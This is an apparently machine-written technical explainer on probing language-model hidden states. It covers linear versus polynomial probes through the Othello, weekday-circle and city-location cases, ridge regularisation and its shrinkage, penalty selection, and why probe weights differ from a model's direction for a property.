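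A network would probably have to keep track of the board to do this, so Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. The rate was 26.7% at best on an untrained copy of the network, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network, but only to 25.4% on the untrained one. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

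The linear probes had extracted almost nothing about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and these are easy to identify because a square is empty until it appears in the list of moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would get half of the remaining 47% wrong, an error rate of 23.5%.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network for a different target, whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

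| Probe | Target | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| With a hidden layer | black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

The two targets are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

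$$c = m \times t$$

This is another case of exclusive-or. If the representation has one direction for *m* and another for *t*, a linear probe cannot predict colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it can multiply *m* and *t*.

Representing discs by ownership also suits the network's task better than representing them by colour, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses ownership by adding the probe's directions to the hidden states, which should turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's. The network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5,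 and concluded that they learn the board's layout too.

The 2022 result was correct for colour, but it did not show that the board had no linear representation. A low score applies only to the target tested, and another description of the same thing may score much higher. However, researchers who try enough descriptions will eventually find one that scores well by luck. The ownership result was not due to luck, because it was tested on 1,000 new games and the predictions changed as expected.

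### How a linear probe scores on a circle

Some variables are cyclic, which makes a single number an awkward target for a probe. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order, and do the same for the months.

Suppose a representation consists only of such a circle, with Monday at an angle of 0 and each following day a seventh of a turn further on. Each day's vector is then the cosine and sine of its angle. A researcher numbers the days from 0 to 6 and fits a linear probe to predict the number. The best one is

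$$\hat{y} = 3 - \cos\theta - 2.08\sin\theta$$

| Day | Number | Vector (cos, sin) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) | 4.00 |

The squared errors add up to 9.4, and guessing 3 every time would give 28, so R² is 0.66. Most of the error comes from Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. If the week started on Sunday, R² would be the same and the large errors would move to Sunday and Saturday. For the twelve months, R² would be 0.63, and as the number of steps in the cycle grows, it approaches 6/π², or about 0.61.

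Other targets do better or worse on the same seven points. A probe for the cosine and another for the sine both score 1. A probe for whether a day belongs to the weekend scores 0.65, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other. A probe for whether a class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday scores only 0.05, although the vector determines the day exactly. (A real hidden state has thousands of other numbers, and with only seven days a probe could use them to fit any timetable at all, so these scores apply to the circle alone.)

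Engels and colleagues used the successful version, a linear probe with two outputs for the cosine and sine. They tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 possible questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In an early layer, moving the hidden state to another day's place on the circle shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with the other day's.

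Even when the days of the week form a circle, the positions between them may not represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's vector slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle tracks time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

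Most of the variation with clock time lay along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move towards "early" or "late" outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. So the days look more like seven separate clusters than points on a continuous ring. A probe for the cosine and sine of the day would score well either way.

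### Where cities are

Longitude is cyclic too, since 180° east and 180° west are the same line. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the hidden states of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Linear probes put the cities in roughly the right places, but neural network probes consistently did better on new cities, especially for GPT-Neo. Chen and colleagues point out that this contradicts Gurnee and Tegmark's earlier finding that nonlinear probes had no advantage on the larger Llama models.

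The difference may come from the models, but the choice of coordinates could also produce such a gap. Suppose a model represented each city as a point on a globe. With latitude φ and longitude λ, the point's position in space is

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

If a model represented places as points on a globe, linear probes could recover their *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates perfectly. A linear probe for longitude would have the weekday problem, which a neural network probe could solve by computing the angle from *x* and *y*. Chen and colleagues trained some probes to minimise distance on the Earth's surface, so that a city just across the 180° line counted as nearby. But these probes still had to output latitude and longitude, so the results cannot distinguish a globe from a more complicated code.

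In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested simpler spatial facts. They gave sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to a version of Llama 3.2. Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, and nonlinear probes did no better.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 2 in 2022, and found that its meaning often varies between papers.

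In the strong version, *all* features that a network uses are linear directions. The weekday circle is a counterexample, and the survey lists others, such as a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. In the weak version, at least *some* features are linear directions. This is hard to refute, because defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the weak version doesn't cover that feature.

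Engels and colleagues add that "linear" can mean either that a feature lies in a flat plane or that it increases along a single direction. The weekday circle is linear only in the first sense, and a linear probe with two outputs can read the plane it lies in. They object to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, which does not count against linear probes as such.

The survey proposes replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one case at a time. Each claim has to specify the model, the layer or other location, the feature and the set of inputs. If *h*(*x*) is the hidden state at that location for input *x*, and *y*(*x*) is the value of the feature, then the feature is linearly represented there if some weights *W* and constant *b* satisfy

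$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(W h(x)+b,\ y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *D* is the distribution of inputs, ℓ measures the error of a prediction, and ε is the average error that the researcher is willing to accept. With squared error, this is a requirement on R²:

$$R^2 \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

A held-out test can refute the claim that valence has an R² of at least 0.6 at layer 20 of this model for the words in this norm, unlike the broader claim that language models represent valence linearly. The definition of the target also matters. In the Othello case, with the same model, layer and games, the claim that the board is represented linearly is false for colour and true for ownership.

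Even closely related features can differ in whether a model represents them linearly. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-J and OLMo 7B that the relation between a country and its capital was linear but the one between a company and its chief executive was not. The linear relations were those whose words often occur together in the training text. If something similar applies to word norms, a probe that predicts a norm well for common words may not do so for rare ones.

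### Why polynomials

The cases so far leave open which probe to try when a linear one fails. The theorem of Lee and Kondor, which singles out polynomial probes, suggests an answer. Its proof compares the final layers of two models with identical outputs. There, each model multiplies its hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Let γ(*x*) be the final hidden state of one model for input *x* and Λ its matrix, and let γ<sub>\*</sub>(*x*) and Λ<sub>\*</sub> be those of the other model. Identical scores mean that

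$$\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The theorem assumes that both hidden states have the same number of dimensions, *d*, that the states of the first model span all of them, and that both matrices have rank *d*, which means that they lose no information about the state. The scores then determine the hidden state, and solving for it gives

$$\gamma_*(x) = B\,\gamma(x), \qquad B = (\Lambda_*^\top\Lambda_*)^{-1}\Lambda_*^\top\Lambda$$

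*B* is the same for every input, and it is reversible because Λ<sub>\*</sub>*B* = Λ and Λ could not have rank *d* if *B* lost a dimension. If the models add a constant to each token's score, the hidden states can also differ by a fixed shift *c*, so the general relation is the affine map γ<sub>\*</sub>(*x*) = *B*γ(*x*) + *c*.

For example, one model might store the numbers (*p*, *q*) where the other stores (*p* + *q*, *p* − *q*), with a matrix that undoes the change. A probe on the second model can recover *p* as half the sum of the two stored numbers. This is still a weighted sum, so linear probes can give the same scores for both models, as the theorem implies.

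The family of all continuous functions can do this too, but it can fit anything. Lee and Kondor also require a probe family to be shallow, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions.

It is easiest to see with a single number *x* why only polynomials meet both requirements. If a family contains *x*³, it must also contain the shifted version

$$(x+1)^3 = x^3 + 3x^2 + 3x + 1$$

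This adds lower powers but never a higher one, so the list 1, *x*, *x*², *x*³ is enough. If the family contains max(0, *x*), the bent line that many neural networks use to build their functions, it must also contain max(0, *x* − 1), max(0, *x* − 2), max(0, *x* − 2.5) and so on. Each bends in a different place, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and no finite list is enough. The full proof rules out every other non-polynomial family too.

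The result depends heavily on the definition of "shallow". A neural network probe with 20 hidden units can also compute the same functions after any affine change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes such networks because adding two of them can require 40 units, so they do not form a family of weighted sums. A researcher who limits probe size in some other way can use these networks and keep the symmetry.

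### What degree two gained

A full degree-two probe has too many coefficients for most datasets, so Lee and Kondor also used a smaller version that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part. This version can represent Othello colour, which is the product of ownership and turn.

They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, as in "the dogs bark". Both must be singular or both plural, so one word's number isn't enough to predict agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for each of the two words, combined the 60 scores, and compared three methods of predicting agreement from them. They measured each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random agreeing pair than to a random non-agreeing one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

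| Model | Linear | Full degree two | Product of two sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The product version beat the linear one by 17 to 20 points. It also beat the full degree-two probe, even though the full version can represent every function the product version can. The full version reached at least 0.995 on its training data, so it was overfitting. Probes trained to find products directly in the hidden states did worse still, scoring 20 to 32 points below the product version.

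The gain was also large for a safety monitor that looks for cases where the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The product version scored 0.976 and the linear version 0.906. In both tests, however, the target was a product by construction, so the results show that degree-two probes can find such targets when they exist, but not how many word ratings have this form.

### From the final layer to the middle

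The proof applies only to the final layer, because it requires a matrix between the hidden state and the output. A middle layer is followed by many nonlinear steps. A network could, for example, cube every number in a middle layer and take the cube roots in the next layer without changing its outputs. The original and cubed versions of the middle layer are not related by an affine map, so a target that is linear in one may not be linear in the other. Real language models have no such step, but they have enough nonlinear computation to recode a middle layer in many ways.

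Part of the argument still holds for the middle layers. Each layer of a language model begins by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, and these can absorb a linear mixing of the state's numbers if we set aside the steps that rescale it. A probe for a middle layer should therefore cope with linear mixing too. But the claim that identical outputs allow no differences except linear mixing fails in these layers, so the case for going no further than polynomials fails as well. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers may have other symmetries and may call for richer probes.

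*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that the theory of linear representations is mostly about the final layer, yet linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and lists this as an open problem. The case for linear probes in the middle layers therefore rests on how well they have worked there. If a probe fails there, the theorem gives no reason to think that the information is absent.

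### Which ratings might be nonlinear

Arousal is an obvious candidate for a psychological norm that a linear probe might miss, because it can be high for both very pleasant and very unpleasant words. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) lists "sex", "gun" and "insanity" as the highest-arousal words in Warriner and colleagues' norm, and "grain", "calm" and "dull" as the lowest.

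Suppose five words have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their arousal is the square of their valence, so 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The best straight line for predicting arousal from valence is flat, with an R² of 0. If the representation contained valence but nothing else related to arousal, a linear probe would miss arousal, but a degree-two probe would predict it perfectly.

Real word vectors are less extreme. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted linear regressions from word vectors to the same norm and reported correlations of .73 for valence, .67 for dominance (how much control a person feels) and .58 for arousal. Arousal's lower correlation could mean that some of it is encoded nonlinearly, but noisier ratings would have the same effect. A correlation of .58 still shows that the vectors contain linear information about arousal. A curved relation between two ratings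 does not imply that the representation encodes either one nonlinearly, because it may have a separate direction for each.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) used ridge regression to find two such directions in the hidden states of language models. Plotted along them, the emotions form a circle, with joy opposite sadness on one axis and excitement opposite relief on the other. Three months earlier, *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) had reported no known study that found such a circle in a standard language model. The circle is partly a product of the method, because the ridge regressions fitted the axes to valence and arousal scores that the model itself gave to the emotions. Still, it suits linear probes better than the circle of weekdays does, because psychologists collect norms for its two coordinates rather than for an emotion's angle.

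Other ratings may combine two properties. Something might seem threatening only if it is both hostile and powerful, so that a hostile but weak thing and a powerful but friendly one both rate low. The rating would then be a product of the two properties, like agreement between subject and verb, and a linear probe could not read it accurately unless the model already had a direction for threat.

The large profiling studies by Hussain and colleagues and by Tikhomirova and Wulff don't show whether any norm is like this, because neither fitted nonlinear probes. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) compared linear and nonlinear methods using vectors from BERT's lowest layer. On a norm with ratings of 534 concepts for 62 properties, such as brightness and taste, partial least squares, a linear method, reached a rank correlation of 0.74, and a neural network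 with one hidden layer reached 0.71. On two norms that list features people name for a concept, the linear method was ahead by 0.01 or 0.02. Earlier studies had found larger differences, which Herasimchyk and colleagues attributed to poor tuning.

This result suggests that a linear probe loses little on most ratings in that norm, but is weak evidence about any one of them. The network had only 20 hidden units and about 480 training concepts, and a single figure for 62 properties could hide a few that are strongly nonlinear.

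A better test for arousal would borrow Lee and Kondor's method of combining probe scores. A researcher could fit a valence probe on the training words, square its centred predictions, and use the result as one extra input to the linear arousal probe. This adds one coefficient instead of millions. A rise in the held-out R² for arousal would show that the vectors contain more information about it than the linear probe alone recovered.

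## What ridge regularisation does to a probe

A linear probe has far fewer coefficients than a degree-two probe, but for a large language model it still has too many for the available ratings to determine. Tikhomirova and Wulff trained each probe on 3,200 words, and Mistral-24B, one of the models they probed, has 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. Fitting those ratings exactly means solving 3,200 equations with 5,120 unknown weights, which generally have infinitely many solutions.

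The same thing happens with one training word and two weights. Suppose the word's vector is (1, 1) and its rating is 2 points above the mean. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all predict this rating exactly. For a new word with the almost identical vector (1, 0.9), they predict 1.9, 2.0 and 11.8. The last set of weights is obviously a bad probe, even though it fits the training data as well as the other two.

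Ridge regression penalises large weights. Hussain and colleagues give three reasons for using it: there may be too few words to determine the weights, the probe may fit noise, and the numbers in a representation may be correlated. If two numbers are nearly the same for every word, a regression without this penalty can give them huge weights of opposite sign that almost cancel, such as 100 and −98.

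Yes-or-no targets also need a penalty because a logistic probe may otherwise have no best set of weights. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that a weighted sum of the hidden state can often separate nearly all the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. If the separation is perfect, each doubling of the weights makes the probe more confident in its correct answers and reduces its error, so the weights can grow without limit unless a penalty on their size stops them.

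### The formula

Let **X** be the table of training vectors, with one row per word, and **y** the list of ratings, both with their means subtracted. Ridge regression finds the weights **w** that minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{y}-\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by the penalty strength α. The solution is

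$$\mathbf{w}=(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}+\alpha\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$$

where **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With more dimensions than words, **X**ᵀ**X** has no inverse. Adding any positive α to its diagonal gives it one, so there is exactly one solution. In the example with one word, both weights become 2/(2 + α). At α = 0.1 they are 0.95, and the probe predicts 1.90 for its training word instead of 2.

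Penalty strengths from different papers are hard to compare because some papers sum the errors over training examples and others average them. Gao and colleagues average them, so when they refit a probe on more examples, they reduce the penalty in proportion. This reduction is equivalent to keeping α fixed in the formula above.

### Shrinkage by direction

The penalty shrinks some weights more than others. To see this, we can describe the word vectors along new axes. The first axis is the direction in which the training words vary most, and each later axis is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. The singular value decomposition of **X** finds these axes and gives a singular value *d*<sub>j</sub> for each. Its square, *d*<sub>j</sub>², is the variance of the training words along axis *j* multiplied by the number of words.

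Along these axes, **X**ᵀ**X** has the values *d*<sub>j</sub>² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the solution splits into one small equation per axis. Let *c*<sub>j</sub> be the sum over all words of the position on axis *j* times the rating. The unpenalised weight is *c*<sub>j</sub>/*d*<sub>j</sub>² and the ridge weight is *c*<sub>j</sub>/(*d*<sub>j</sub>² + α). Dividing the second by the first shows how much of the weight survives:

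$$s_j=\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\alpha}$$

At α = 1,000, a direction with *d*² = 10,000 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with *d*² = 100 keeps 9%. If the words don't vary at all along a direction, its ridge weight is 0.

The sum of these fractions is the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

$$\mathrm{df}(\alpha)=\sum_j\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\alpha}$$

This table gives the fractions for an invented representation with five directions.

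| *d*² | α = 100 | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 3.49 | 2.50 | 1.51 |

The probe has five weights per column, but at α = 1,000 it has about as much freedom to fit the ratings as an unpenalised probe with 2.5 weights per column.

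Tikhomirova and Wulff allowed penalties between 1,000 and 10,000. Suppose the 5,120 numbers each have a variance of 1 across the 3,200 training words. The values of *d*² then add up to 3,200 × 5,120, or about 16.4 million. The effective degrees of freedom are highest if this total is spread evenly over the 3,199 directions in which the words can vary, which gives about 2,680 at α = 1,000 and 1,080 at α = 10,000. Any real representation varies more in some directions than in others, so the true figures would be lower.

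### Faint encoding

Suppose a representation encodes two properties perfectly, each along its own direction and without any noise. Valence lies along a direction with *d*² = 10,000 and some other property along one with *d*² = 100. The ridge probe predicts each rating's distance from the mean, multiplied by the fraction *s* that survives. If new words vary in the same way as the training words, the score is

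$$R^2=1-(1-s)^2$$

At α = 1,000, valence scores 0.99 and the other property scores 0.17. Both are fully present and perfectly linear, but the second is faint, meaning that it accounts for little of the variation between word vectors. (The correlation between predictions and ratings would be 1 for both, because multiplying predictions by a constant doesn't affect a correlation.)

A low ridge score can therefore mean that the information is absent, nonlinear or faint. Reducing α would raise the score of the faint property here, but it would also let the probe fit noise along the thousands of other faint directions in a hidden state. With a limited number of rated words, faint information is hard to extract. It seems reasonable to treat this difficulty as a weakness of the representation, as long as we don't take a low score to mean that the information is absent.

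When a target depends on several directions, multiplying all the predictions by a constant cannot undo the shrinkage. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes an example in which the change in networks early in training amounted to scaling up a ridge regression's predictions uniformly. The scaling made up for the shrinkage along high-variance directions, but the predictions were still too small along low-variance ones compared with an unpenalised fit.

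### Stretching and rotating the coordinates

How much ridge shrinks a weight depends on the variance of its input, and therefore on the units of measurement. *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (2019) shows this with a single training example that has input *b* and target 1. The ridge weight is *b*/(*b*² + α), so the prediction is *b*²/(*b*² + α). With *b* = 1 and α = 1, this is 0.5. Recording the same input in units a tenth the size changes *b* to 10 and raises the prediction to 0.99. An unpenalised regression would divide its weight by 10 and predict 1 both times.

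More generally, suppose an invertible matrix **B** turns each vector **x** into **Bx**. A probe with weights **u** on the new vectors makes the same predictions as one with weights **w** = **B**ᵀ**u** on the old ones. The probe can therefore still make any set of predictions it could make before, but the ridge penalty now depends on the squared size of **u** instead of **w**. The two sizes are always equal only if **B** is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the vectors without stretching them. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) derives the same result for classifiers, where any invertible transformation leaves an unpenalised fit's predictions unchanged, but only an orthogonal one is guaranteed to do so for a ridge fit.

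Ridge probes thus lack the stability under linear mixing that Lee and Kondor ask of a probe family. Two models with identical outputs could get different ridge scores for valence because one stores the relevant direction on a smaller scale. Unpenalised probes avoid this only when there are more words than dimensions, because otherwise they have no unique solution.

Researchers often standardise the numbers in a representation before fitting a probe, dividing each by its standard deviation across the training words. This stretches the coordinates, which changes what a ridge probe finds. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 across 1,000 words, and a different property depends on each. This table gives the R² for each property at α = 1,000.

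| Property depends on | *d*² before | R² before | *d*² after | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with large spread | 100,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Number with small spread | 10 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.75 |

Before standardising, a researcher would report that the representation encodes the first property but not the second, even though the two look equally readable afterwards. Gao and colleagues standardise so that a few high-variance numbers do not dominate the choice of penalty. This is a good reason, but standardising also amplifies any number that varies little because it contains only noise. Since either choice can affect the results, a study should report whether it standardised.

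Standardising the individual numbers doesn't equalise the variance of the directions. If a hundred of the numbers rise and fall together, the direction they share still has a very large *d*². Whitening stretches the vectors until all directions have the same variance. With more words than dimensions, a ridge probe on whitened vectors shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so its predictions are just those of an unpenalised probe, scaled down. Ridge therefore improves predictions mainly when the high-variance directions are the ones that matter for the target.

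### Choosing the penalty

Researchers choose α by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on words that the probe was not fitted on. The test words can't be used for this, hence the two loops of nested cross-validation. With 4,000 words and five parts in each loop, it goes as follows:

1. Set aside 800 words for testing, leaving 3,200.
2. For each candidate α, run five-fold cross-validation within the 3,200 words, fitting the probe on 2,560 and scoring it on 640 each time.
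3. Refit the probe on all 3,200 words with the best α.
4. Score it once on the 800 test words.
5. Repeat everything with the other four test sets and average the five test scores.

With 11 candidate penalties, this takes 280 fits for one score, and the chosen penalty may differ between the five rounds. Any standardising must also be based only on the training data. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) does not use its test data for standardising, fitting or choosing the penalty.

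Gao and colleagues trained logistic probes on every layer of six language models for six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is sarcastic. Choosing the penalty separately for each model, layer and question raised average accuracy by 3.5 points over a fixed penalty. The gain varied a lot; on the largest Qwen model, it was 7.7 points for hate speech but only 0.1 for statements about cities, where both probes were already above 93%.

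The range of penalties searched also matters. Hussain and colleagues searched from 0.00001 to 100,000, a far wider range than Tikhomirova and Wulff used. The narrower range may explain why Tikhomirova and Wulff got negative scores for shuffled ratings. When there is nothing to learn, a strong enough penalty makes the probe predict the mean, which gives an R² of about 0. Scores as low as −0.58 suggest that a penalty of 10,000 was sometimes too weak.

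This affects the study's main results, because selectivity is the real score minus the shuffled score. A shuffled score of −0.58 adds 0.58 to a norm's selectivity without the probe predicting the norm any better. The choice of measure also affects which layer looks best. For the five BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 30% of cases by R², but in only 7% by selectivity. Since selectivity differs from R² only by the shuffled score, that score must vary from layer to layer. How far it falls below 0 depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the scale of the hidden states, so part of the disagreement may come from the penalty range and not from what the layers encode.

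### One profile, many penalties

Hussain and colleagues tuned α separately for every pair of norm and representation, so the probes in a content profile differ in capacity even though they are all linear. In the five-direction example, the probe for a norm with clean ratings might get α = 100, which gives it 3.49 effective degrees of freedom, while the probe for a noisy norm might get α = 10,000, which gives it 1.51. The second probe would make almost no use of the three faintest directions, even if the noisy norm depended on them.

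This difference can account for part of the gap between two norms in a profile. Noise lowers a norm's score directly, and it also leads to a stronger penalty, which hides information about the norm that the representation encodes only weakly.

Using one penalty for all norms would be no fairer, because it would be too strong for some and too weak for others, and the scores would then partly reflect how well the penalty suited each norm. Separate tuning at least shows how well a ridge probe can predict each norm from the number of words available. A profile could also report the effective degrees of freedom next to each R², which would partly meet Ivanova and colleagues' proposal to report probe complexity.

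### Lasso and limits on rank

The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the numbers in the representation. That is useful if each number has its own meaning, but in word vectors and hidden states they usually don't. The lasso depends on the choice of axes more than ridge does. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41.

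A model's training leaves the coordinates of its representations partly arbitrary, and a target that depends on few numbers in one coordinate system may depend on many in another. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) uses ridge for this reason. Lee and Kondor tested a case of this coordinate dependence on artificial data. They limited a degree-two probe to 50 terms, then changed the coordinates and kept the same 50 terms. The probe's R² fell to −18.3, while a full degree-two probe could be converted to the new coordinates without loss.

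Another way to restrict a probe is to limit its rank, the number of different weighted sums it can use. This has no effect on a probe for a single rating, which uses only one, but it can restrict a probe that predicts several things at once, such as Hewitt and Liang's 45 parts of speech. All the norms in a profile could share, say, 20 weighted sums, but each norm's score would then depend on which other norms were included.

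Researchers can also limit the input by keeping only the directions in which the vectors vary most, known as the principal components. This method deletes the directions in which the vectors vary less, whereas ridge shrinks them gradually. Lee and Kondor tested several methods of transferring probes between two artificial representations. Transfer through the principal components was 99.6% accurate when the representations contained only the relevant properties, but accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when the representations also contained 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation.

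This table compares the methods, assuming more words than dimensions.

| Method | Same predictions after rotating? | Same predictions after stretching? |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge | Yes | No |
| Lasso | No | No |
| Largest principal components only | Yes | No |
| Limited rank across several targets, no penalty | Yes | Yes |

Ridge is a sensible default for single norms and wide hidden states. It always has a unique solution, and rotations don't affect it. Its scores depend on scale, but the other practical options for a single norm have the same problem.

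### Why the weights are not the model's direction for a property

A fitted probe has one weight for each number in the representation, so the weights form a direction in the same space as the word vectors. Calling this the model's "valence direction" is a mistake, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They wrote about brain recordings, but the same mathematics applies to probes.

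Their simplest example also applies to probes. Suppose the first number in a word vector is the word's valence plus its frequency, and the second number is its frequency alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives valence exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second number contains nothing about valence, but its weight is as large as the first number's because it cancels out the frequency in the first number.

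Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, because they extract the property and remove everything else. The *pattern* is their term for the direction in which the vectors change when the property changes. In this example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), since raising a word's valence changes only the first number. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative number twice the weight of the informative one.

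The two directions generally agree only when the numbers in the representation are uncorrelated and vary equally. For a single target, the pattern follows from the weights by

$$\mathbf{a}=\frac{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the vectors and ŷ the probe's prediction. Each entry of **a** is therefore the covariance of one number with the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction.

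Ridge changes the weights' direction as well as their size. Suppose there are 1,000 words, and valence and frequency are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 for valence and 4 for frequency.

| α | First weight | Second weight | Second ÷ first | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | −0.29 | −0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.29 | 0.13 |

As α grows, the weights turn towards the pattern (1, 0). In the ridge formula, a very large α outweighs **X**ᵀ**X** and leaves weights proportional to **X**ᵀ**y**, the covariance of each number with the ratings. But the probe gets worse at predicting, because it no longer cancels the frequency. A researcher who chooses the α that predicts best will usually get weights between the filter and the pattern. How close they are to each depends on the noise and the number of words.

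Haufe and colleagues found the same tendency in simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated with it at 0.44, those of a lasso-type classifier at 0.65 and those of a ridge-type classifier at 0.76. Patterns computed from the same classifiers correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers consistently gave large weights to an area without signal across repetitions, so a significance test would not have revealed the mistake. They conclude that regularisation does not make weights interpretable, though they still recommend it when data are scarce, because better predictions give better patterns.

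The same caution applies to language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained ridge-type probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a run without such reasoning would lead to the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question from the average hidden state of each class. They did not use the probes' weights as directions because a classifier's weights also cancel noise and need not point along the difference between the two classes. Averaging keeps what the states in a class share and partly cancels what is particular to single tokens.

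For a yes-or-no property, the difference between the two class averages is proportional to the covariance of each number in the representation with the labels. It is therefore a pattern, and describes how the representation varies with the property better than a ridge probe's direction does. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, this direction changed less than that of a tuned ridge probe when they dropped a random fifth of the examples, but its accuracy was 7 points lower on average.

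*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of models that represent molecules, treats ridge regression as a way to measure how readable a chemical property is, but takes the weights of an unpenalised regression as the cleaner direction for altering molecules. Haufe and colleagues' simulation gives a reason to doubt this choice, since the unpenalised weights were the furthest from the true pattern. But the simulation did not test which direction works best for changing a model's output.

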